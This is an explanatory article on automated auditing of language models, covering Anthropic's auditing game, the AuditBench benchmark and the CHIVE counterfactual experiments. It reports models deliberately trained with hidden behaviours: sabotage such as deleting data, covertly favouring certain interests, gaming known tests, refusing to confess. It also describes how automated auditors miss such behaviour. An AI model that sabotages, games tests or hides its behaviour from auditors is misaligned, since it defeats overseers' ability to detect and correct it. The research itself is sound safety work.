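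In the original game, the investigator agent could chat with the model, search its training data and use interpretability tools. It found the cause in 13 per cent of runs. Boyer (2025), in notes on the work for a reading group, gives the length of a run as three to eight hours. To find the cause, the agent needed either the interpretability tools or a way to search the training data by meaning, and it tended to fixate on its early ideas.

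Anthropic also published the full record of a winning run, which lasted 780 turns. At turn 30 the agent blamed a commercial bias in the reward model. At turn 126 it searched the training data and found an invented Oxford study, and by turn 132 it had concluded that the model had learned its habits from fictional research. Over almost 650 more turns, it widened this into a theory of coordinated fabrication across nearly all fields of knowledge. Its final report lists 139 behaviours, more than twice as many as the researchers had planted. Some appear several times, and others, such as giving several examples when one is enough, could describe almost any chatbot. The report contains the right answer, but a reader who didn't already know it would have to search for it.

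The evaluation agent builds a test for a behaviour from a description of it. In 88 per cent of runs, the test distinguished a model with the behaviour from one without it. According to Boyer, the behaviours the agent failed on were self-promotion, deliberately poor research, and writing code only to pass known tests.

The red-teaming agent holds hundreds of conversations with a model to provoke bad behaviour, and it uncovered 7 of 10 planted behaviours. A person still had to read the transcripts it flagged. Boyer notes that in the tests of these two agents, the behaviours came from hidden instructions instead of training, and that the red-teaming agent sometimes used those instructions to uncover the behaviour. An agent can't do this when the behaviour was trained into the model's weights.

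The investigator's 13 per cent may also be too high, because Anthropic developed and tested the agent on the same game. Anthropic took measures against overfitting but still lists this overlap among the main limitations.

### Ten runs instead of one

Agents are easy to copy, so the obvious remedy for a low success rate is to run more of them. If each run has a 13 per cent chance of success and the runs are independent, the chance that at least one of ten succeeds is 1 − 0.87¹⁰, or about 75 per cent.

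Anthropic pooled its runs by giving their findings (ten reports, according to Boyer) to another agent, which produced its own answer. This agent succeeded 42 per cent of the time, much better than 13 per cent but well short of 75 per cent.

The shortfall probably comes from choosing among the reports. The runs all investigated the same model from the same starting point and differed only by chance, so it is reasonable to treat them as independent. If 75 per cent of the sets of ten reports contained the right answer, the pooling agent must have failed to recognise it in at least 33 of every 75 such sets. Researchers can compare every report with the known answer in a game, but nobody has the answer in a real audit, where one correct report may be among nine confident wrong ones.

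Repeated runs by AI agents are not independent when nobody knows how hard it is to find the planted behaviour in a given model. Bowkis and colleagues warned that copies of one AI model probably share blind spots. Suppose that each run has a 50 per cent chance of finding the behaviour in each of 26 models, and no chance in another 74. The average success rate is 13 per cent. Ten runs per model would uncover the behaviour in only about 26 models, and further runs would add almost nothing. If every run had an independent 13 per cent chance of success, ten runs per model would uncover it in about 75.

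Pooling results from many transcripts can hide evidence, as an Anthropic experiment from January 2026 shows. For *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to sabotage work at Anthropic, for example by deleting data, and kept two harmless versions for comparison. An automated auditor produced about 2,100 transcripts per model, with scores and a summary. Its summaries and average scores revealed only one of the three saboteurs. A human researcher who also read some of the highest-scoring transcripts classified all five models correctly within two hours.

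The automated auditor had almost always flagged the sabotage in individual transcripts, but those flags were lost among thousands of others for milder misbehaviour. The harmless versions also misbehaved more than the released Claude Sonnet 4.5. Treutlein and colleagues say that if the saboteurs had been compared with the released model, the scores alone would have been enough to identify them. None of the saboteurs had learned to conceal its sabotage, so one that had could be harder to catch, even with a person reading the transcripts.

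### AuditBench: 56 models and 13 sets of tools

A single game can't show which tools work in general, so Sheshadri and colleagues planted 14 behaviours in Llama 3.3 70B, an openly available model. The behaviours include flattering the user, quietly favouring Russia's interests, and giving only positive feedback to people from Anthropic. They planted each one in two ways, by training on sample conversations or on documents describing the behaviour. They then trained the models not to confess, using either a milder method (training on evasive replies) or a stronger one (also penalising confessions). This gave 14 × 2 × 2 = 56 models.

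The investigator was an agent running Claude Haiku 4.5. It could generate up to 25,000 tokens while investigating a model, and then it made ten guesses. A run counted as a success if any guess was right. The benchmark used 16 runs per model with each of 13 sets of tools, for a total of 11,648 investigations, far more than human teams could carry out.

Three tools change the format of the conversation to draw out the model's planted behaviour. The agent can give the model raw text to continue, have it write the user's messages, or supply the opening words of its reply. In the "scaffolded" versions, another AI model writes a varied batch of prompts for the tool and returns all the results.

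| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Raw text to continue, scaffolded | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's messages, scaffolded | 53.2% |
| Opening words of a reply, scaffolded | 51.6% |
| The same three tools without scaffolding | 34.5–35.0% |
| Transcripts from Petri, a red-teaming tool | 30.9% |
| Honesty steering | 22.3% |

Honesty steering adds a pattern to the model's activations that is supposed to make it more honest. It was one of five tools that used the model's internals, and none of the five did as well overall as the best scaffolded tools. The five did raise the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent on the easiest group of models, which had learned from documents and had the milder training against confession. In this benchmark, running a model on many different inputs therefore helped more than reading its activations.

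The agents did much worse on the models that had learned from conversations and had the stronger training against confession. Their average success rate across tools was 22.2 per cent, compared with 51.3 per cent for the easiest group, and no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

### Good evidence that agents fail to use

Sheshadri and colleagues also tested the tools without an agent. According to their summary on Anthropic's blog, they applied a tool to each model and had a language model judge whether the output contained enough information to identify the behaviour. Tools that did well in this test often failed to help the investigator agent. They call this the tool-to-agent gap and found three causes for it.

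Agents neglect their tools. In two thirds of the runs where raw text continuation was available, the agent never tried it. The scaffolded version did better largely because it supplied the variety and persistence that the agent lacked.

Tools can also distract agents. Under honesty steering, models often claimed to have faults they didn't have, and agents pursued these false leads instead of continuing with ordinary questions. Agents given Petri's transcripts questioned the model themselves about a third as often as agents without the transcripts.

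An agent may not think of the right hypothesis even when it has good evidence. One model had learned to write code that passed only the known tests. A sparse autoencoder found features for the input and output formats of programming competitions, which were a clue to the behaviour, but agents then asked general questions about puzzles and code.

The autoencoder was sometimes enough for agents to find a planted behaviour. In the easiest group of models, agents with ordinary chat found a bias against AI regulation in 1 of 16 runs. They found it in 8 runs when shown the autoencoder's features for governance and regulation, and in 15 with either of two scaffolded tools.

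Claude Haiku 4.5 is a small model from 2025, and Sheshadri and colleagues think the gap may narrow as agents improve. A stronger agent would probably remember to use its tools, but might still struggle to think of the right hypothesis.

### Newer tools on the same models

Later work has used planted behaviours as training data. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) planted behaviours in almost 600 copies of Llama 3.3 70B. They trained one small set of extra weights, the adapter, that makes each copy describe its own behaviour. They hope the adapter will do the same for a model whose behaviour nobody knows.

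On AuditBench, agents with the adapter succeeded 59 per cent of the time, compared with 53 per cent for agents with the next best tool in that comparison. The lead may be smaller, since Sheshadri and colleagues' latest figure for their best tool is 58 per cent.

The adapter did less well on an open copy of the model from the original game. Anthropic had found that simple questioning failed to uncover that model's goal. With the adapter, the model's answers revealed 16 of its 52 planted behaviours, up from 2, but never mentioned the goal of getting high scores from a reward model. An auditor would still have had to infer that goal from the behaviours.

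Honesty steering worked much better when other researchers rebuilt it. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) used new examples to find the honesty pattern and added the pattern in a different way. On the models that had learned from documents, the new version had a success rate of 83 to 91 per cent, compared with 35 to 39 per cent for the original. This is about the same as scaffolded text continuation on those models. The low ranking of tools that use internals may therefore reflect how well people had built them, though the new version has not yet been tested on the harder half of the benchmark.

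Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used the original game to test their tool for translating activations into text. Agents with the tool found the cause of the misbehaviour more often than agents with other tools, and could find it without seeing the training data. Withholding the data makes the game more realistic, because an outside auditor seldom has a company's training data. It also prevents agents from finding the invented studies by searching the data.

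### Are planted behaviours easier to find?

Planting a behaviour usually means briefly training a finished model on one narrow subject, which leaves detectable traces in the model. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) examined 33 such models. Sheshadri and colleagues report that an agent comparing activations from before and after the training could infer the subject of the training much more accurately than agents that only asked questions. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviours using Model Diffing* found that the change in the weights is also concentrated, so keeping only its main direction isolates the planted behaviour. A tendency that developed gradually, along with everything else a model learned, might not leave such a compact trace.

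Other evidence suggests that planted behaviours can be harder to find. Sheshadri and colleagues trained their models specifically to resist confession, which a model with an accidental fault may never have learned to do. Some planted behaviours are also weak. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) screened 13 models from AuditBench's smaller set, built on Qwen3-14B. Only seven showed their planted behaviour on more than half of the prompts meant to trigger it, and clearly more often than the original model did. An agent may miss the behaviour in one of the other six because it is barely present.

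Crude training can also damage a model in ways that hide the behaviour. *How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) describes models with a secret rule for deciding whether to buy a car. The original training had taught some of them to answer only "yes" or "no", so they gave no reasons when an auditor asked for them. Across 19 small models with harmless quirks, a tool that turns activations into likely next words revealed more about the quirk in models that had kept more of their general knowledge (correlation 0.76).

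Wang and colleagues then planted medical biases and had an agent audit 163 models. Activations revealed more about a racial bias in models that had kept more of their medical accuracy (a correlation of 0.49), but less about a gender bias in models that had kept more of their conversational ability (−0.40). More realistic models can be either easier or harder to audit, so researchers can't estimate how well agents would do on a real fault by adjusting AuditBench's success rates by a fixed amount. Anthropic's agents have also found behaviours that nobody planted, for example in Claude 4, but researchers can count how often an agent misses a behaviour only if they planted it.

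## Explanations checked by rerunning the model

When a model does something strange that nobody deliberately built in, researchers have no known correct explanation to compare theirs with. They can still test an explanation by changing part of the prompt, rerunning the model and seeing whether the behaviour stops. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) had AI agents do this thousands of times in *Would this change your answer?*, a study from Anthropic's fellowship programme. The researchers used the results to test whether reading a model's activations helps explain its behaviour.

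### Thousands of investigations from real conversations

Their system, CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits), has four steps:

1. Software runs the model under study on thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations with chatbots, and collects 30 responses to each.
2. Claude Opus 4.6 reads the responses and flags unexpected behaviour. It also writes a yes-or-no question for deciding whether a response shows that behaviour.
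3. An agent proposes causes and tests them with 5 to 15 edits to the prompt. After each edit, the model under study gives 30 new responses, and another AI model uses the yes-or-no question to count how many show the behaviour.
4. A separate judge reviews the experiments and scores how well they support the agent's explanation.

The judge is also Claude Opus 4.6, so it may share the agent's blind spots. A full investigation costs about $1.90. A cheaper version, with fewer edits and 10 responses per edit, produced 28,330 investigations for about $26,000, not counting the cost of running the model under study.

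The second step took the most human effort. When Claude had only written instructions, it flagged dull and repetitive behaviours, so the researchers kept reviewing its choices and collected 185 examples to guide it. CHIVE falls between the middle and highest degrees of automation. Software picks the behaviours, causes and experiments, but people decided what counts as interesting, and the results of one investigation don't influence the next.

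CHIVE needs only a model's responses, so outsiders could also use it on closed models.

### Two names that cause a coding error

One investigation began when a user asked Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, to explain an animation script. The script contained a function called randomNum(max, min), which multiplies a random number between 0 and 1 by "max", rounds down and adds "min". If the two values are 10 and 2, the first two steps give a whole number from 0 to 9, and adding 2 gives a result from 2 to 11. Gemma said the result would be from 2 to 9, and it misdescribed the range in 26 of 30 responses. The agent tried these edits, among others:

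| Edit to the prompt | Responses with the error |
|---|---|
| None | 87% |
| Rename "max" and "min" to "a" and "b" | 3% |
| Rename only "max", to "a" | 17% |
| Rename only "min", to "offset" | 7% |
| Rename them to "upper" and "lower" | 57% |
| Remove the rest of the script | 93% |
| Add a comment explaining what the two values do | 73% |
| Ask Gemma to find bugs | 43% |

The agent concluded that the two names together bias Gemma toward a range from "min" to "max", even after it has done the arithmetic correctly. The renaming experiments support this well. Changing either name removes most of the error, and "upper" and "lower", which also suggest a range, bring much of it back.

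The last row fits less well. The agent rejected the idea that Gemma was avoiding mentioning a bug, because the error persisted when Gemma was asked for bugs. But asking for bugs halved the error, so the names may not be the whole explanation. Karvonen and colleagues expect many of the written explanations to be incomplete or partly wrong, and use only the measured rates as ground truth.

### Predicting what an edit will do

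A good explanation should help someone predict what the model will do when the prompt changes. Limpijankit, Chen and colleagues (2025) call this property counterfactual simulatability in *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks*. If the names in the prompt cause Gemma's error, changing them should remove it, and researchers can test this by running the edited prompt.

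Gemma starts every run in the same state, with no memory of the last. Nobody can rerun a person this way. If a programmer misreads the function, and an experimenter renames the two values and asks again, the programmer's memory of the first attempt may affect the second answer. The experimenter could instead show the two versions to two large groups, but that would measure the average effect of the names, not why this programmer went wrong.

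A model can give different responses from the same state because it usually chooses its words partly at random. This is why Beckers (2026), in *Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models*, writes of what a model's output "would – or might" have been. Karvonen and colleagues deal with this by comparing rates, but chance still affects the comparison. If the true rate is 50 per cent both before and after an edit, two rates measured from 30 responses each will typically differ by about 13 percentage points.

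The researchers therefore counted an edit as changing the behaviour only if the rate moved by at least 50 points, and as having no effect only if it moved by at most 15. Asking Gemma to find bugs moved the rate by 44 points, so that edit fell into neither group. The edits that had no effect were still plausible, because the agent had thought each one worth testing. The researchers removed vague causes, edits that changed several things at once, and results that did not repeat. This left 1,294 claims, each stating that a particular edit would change a particular behaviour in Gemma.

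### Reading activations or just the transcript

A predictor agent saw the original transcript and one claim, and estimated the probability that the claim was true. The researchers compared a predictor that had only the transcript with predictors that could also call one of three tools up to five times:

- **Activation oracle:** a copy of a language model that answers questions about another model's activations. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) explains that the activation goes into the copy's first layer along with the question.
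- **Natural-language autoencoder:** the tool that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues developed to describe activations in words. The predictor could choose up to 32 tokens per call.
- **Sparse autoencoder:** this returned the 15 most active features at each chosen token, with a description of each.

All three had helped agents find planted behaviours. Each score below is the chance that a predictor rates a randomly chosen true claim as more likely than a randomly chosen false one. Guessing would score 0.5.

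| Information available | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript only | 0.819 | 0.793 | 0.814 |
| With activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.784 | 0.810 |
| With natural-language autoencoder | 0.812 | 0.654 | 0.808 |
| With sparse autoencoder | 0.809 | 0.746 | 0.812 |

No tool improved any predictor, and two made Gemini's predictions clearly worse. The tools also failed to help Claude predict a second model, Qwen3-8B, whether or not Qwen reasoned in writing before it answered. Karvonen and colleagues varied the numbers of calls and tokens, and had Claude Fable 5 optimise the prompts and settings overnight, but saw no gain.

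A tool can seem informative when it only repeats what the transcript already shows. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites evidence that a predictor can solve existing benchmarks for such tools from the transcript alone, so evaluations need to compare each tool with a transcript-only predictor.

### The cause and the behaviour, but not the link

The tools did change the predictors' answers, sometimes for the better. Gemma once recommended MiniLM for building a chatbot, although MiniLM can't generate text. The edit added that the chatbot must reply in natural language. From the transcript alone, the predictor gave a 50 per cent chance that this would change the recommendation. The natural-language autoencoder's descriptions contained no sign that Gemma distinguished models that can generate text from those that can't, so the predictor lowered its estimate to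 25 per cent. The edit did not change the recommendation.

In another case, a user asked what goals streamers on Twitch set, and Gemma looked up the channel "xqc", which the user hadn't mentioned. The channel was the default setting of an unrelated tool in the prompt, and changing that default stopped the behaviour. The autoencoder's descriptions suggested that Gemma was thinking of famous streamers, and xQc is one, so the predictor wrongly concluded that the default didn't matter.

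The tools' outputs usually mentioned both the part of the prompt under test and the behaviour, but almost never connected them. Karvonen and colleagues checked 479 claims in which the edit did change the behaviour, and the autoencoder's descriptions stated the causal link in three of them. Weaker clues were common, but adding them to the transcript-only predictions raised the score by only 0.001.

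The descriptions also made Claude more likely to answer that an edit would have no effect. This raised its accuracy from 74 to 81 per cent when the edit had no effect, but lowered it from 73 to 63 per cent when the edit changed the behaviour.

A planted behaviour often shows up in the activations as a concept that is absent from the prompt, so an agent can look for concepts that don't fit the prompt. In CHIVE's cases, the cause is already in the prompt, alongside many irrelevant details. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that the causal link may be visible only in the weights or circuits, or that the activations contain it but current tools don't reveal it.

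*Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) offers some support for the first possibility. Bazzani and Mossing asked Qwen3-8B a series of 31 multiple-choice questions, with a black square marking the right answer to the first 30 and a wrong answer to the last. When Qwen got the last question wrong, a judge read the autoencoder's description and decided whether the square had caused the error. The researchers also gave the autoencoder activations from more layers and earlier tokens, and trained it to make fewer false claims. These changes improved its results on most of their tests but not on this one. They suggest that activations may carry little information about what the model would have done otherwise.

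An activation comes from one run, but a causal claim also concerns what would happen in a run that hasn't taken place. Activation patching can test such a claim by changing activations and rerunning the model. The researchers ruled it out here because it would come close to running the experiment whose result the predictor had to predict. The negative result therefore covers only predictors that could read activations without changing them.

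### Training models to predict themselves

Karvonen and colleagues also used CHIVE's results to train Qwen3-8B and the much larger Qwen3.5-397B to predict whether a given edit would change their own behaviour. On investigations held out from training, both models improved substantially and scored within 0.03 of Claude Opus 4.8 given the same transcripts.

The training also helped on a task it didn't include. A user described a personal conflict, stated an opinion about who was in the wrong and asked the model for its verdict. The model was then asked whether its verdict would have been different without that opinion. Before training, Qwen3-8B always answered yes. Afterwards, it answered yes in 82 per cent of the cases where the opinion had changed its verdict and in only 9 per cent of those where it hadn't. The larger model still rarely answered yes, and did so in only 11 per cent of the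 cases where the opinion had changed its verdict.

This improvement doesn't show that the models had learned to examine their own workings. When the researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B on the same data about Qwen3-8B, it predicted Qwen's behaviour as well as Qwen did, so both may have learned only how Qwen tends to behave.

*Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) found a clear advantage for self-knowledge. The researchers trained Qwen3.6-27B to answer questions about its own behaviour in a separate role, the observer. On tests that included detecting sycophancy and cheating on coding tasks, the observer scored 0.907 on the same scale, compared with 0.828 for a stronger model reading the transcript and 0.796 for an activation oracle. Two larger models trained on the same data scored only 0.684 and 0.647. The observer shares the assistant's weights and activations, so the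 result suggests that access to a model's internals can help. But the study covers only one model and does not establish whether the observer reports internal states or has only learned to model the assistant's behaviour.

### Experiments on behaviour and the case for looking inside

CHIVE is strong evidence that agents can automate experiments on a model's behaviour. The cheaper version alone ran roughly 140,000 to 230,000 experiments, at five to eight edits per investigation. It relied on being able to copy, reset and quickly run a model, but did not use the model's activations, so its success supports the arguments from repeatability, speed and easy checking, but not the argument that reading a network's internals makes it easier to explain. *Interpretability Propositional and Mechanistic Needs Behavior* draws a parallel with neuroscience, where researchers have argued that understanding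 the brain also requires studying behaviour.

Predicting these edits isn't useful in itself, because anyone who can run the model can get the answer directly. Karvonen and colleagues use the test as a proxy for harder questions that nobody can check by running the model. Most of the behaviours are fairly simple, such as coding mistakes or odd choices in stories. More sophisticated behaviour, such as writing code to fool a grader, may leave clearer patterns in the activations.

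Before releasing a model, Anthropic often uses these tools to investigate the model's beliefs, such as whether it saw bypassing a permission as legitimate. In their summary on Anthropic's blog, Karvonen and colleagues argue that finding such a belief is reassuring only if the model would not have bypassed the permission without that belief, which is again a causal claim. They recommend treating causal claims from these tools as only suggestive until the tools do better on tests like theirs.

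Karvonen and colleagues tested another defence of the tools, that they suggest explanations nobody would have thought of. They took four cases in which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had used the natural-language autoencoder to find the cause of a behaviour, and gave two older Claude models only a description of the behaviour. In every case, both models named the cause within three guesses at least 60 per cent of the time. But the researchers knew the causes when they wrote the descriptions, which may have made guessing easier.

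In a comment on *Evaluating Explanations of LLM Behavior In The Wild with Counterfactual Experiments*, Samuel Marks, one of the researchers, wrote that the tools could plausibly have helped even on this test. For example, Qwen3-8B had to pick two shows from a list of 14, and it always included *Phineas and Ferb*. Its written reasoning cited the show's popularity, but when the agent moved the show from the top of the list to the bottom, Qwen picked it in only 4 of 30 responses. A tool could have revealed that the show's position mattered. Another commenter suggested that Qwen might just be following a pattern in its training data, where lists often start with the best show. There would then be little internal reasoning for a tool to detect.

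Marks expects the tools to be most useful where experiments on behaviour are hardest. For example, a model might avoid harming someone only because it recognises that it is being tested. To check this by changing the prompt, researchers would need a scenario that convinced the model it could really kill a person. If they can't build that scenario, they also can't use it to check a tool's answer.
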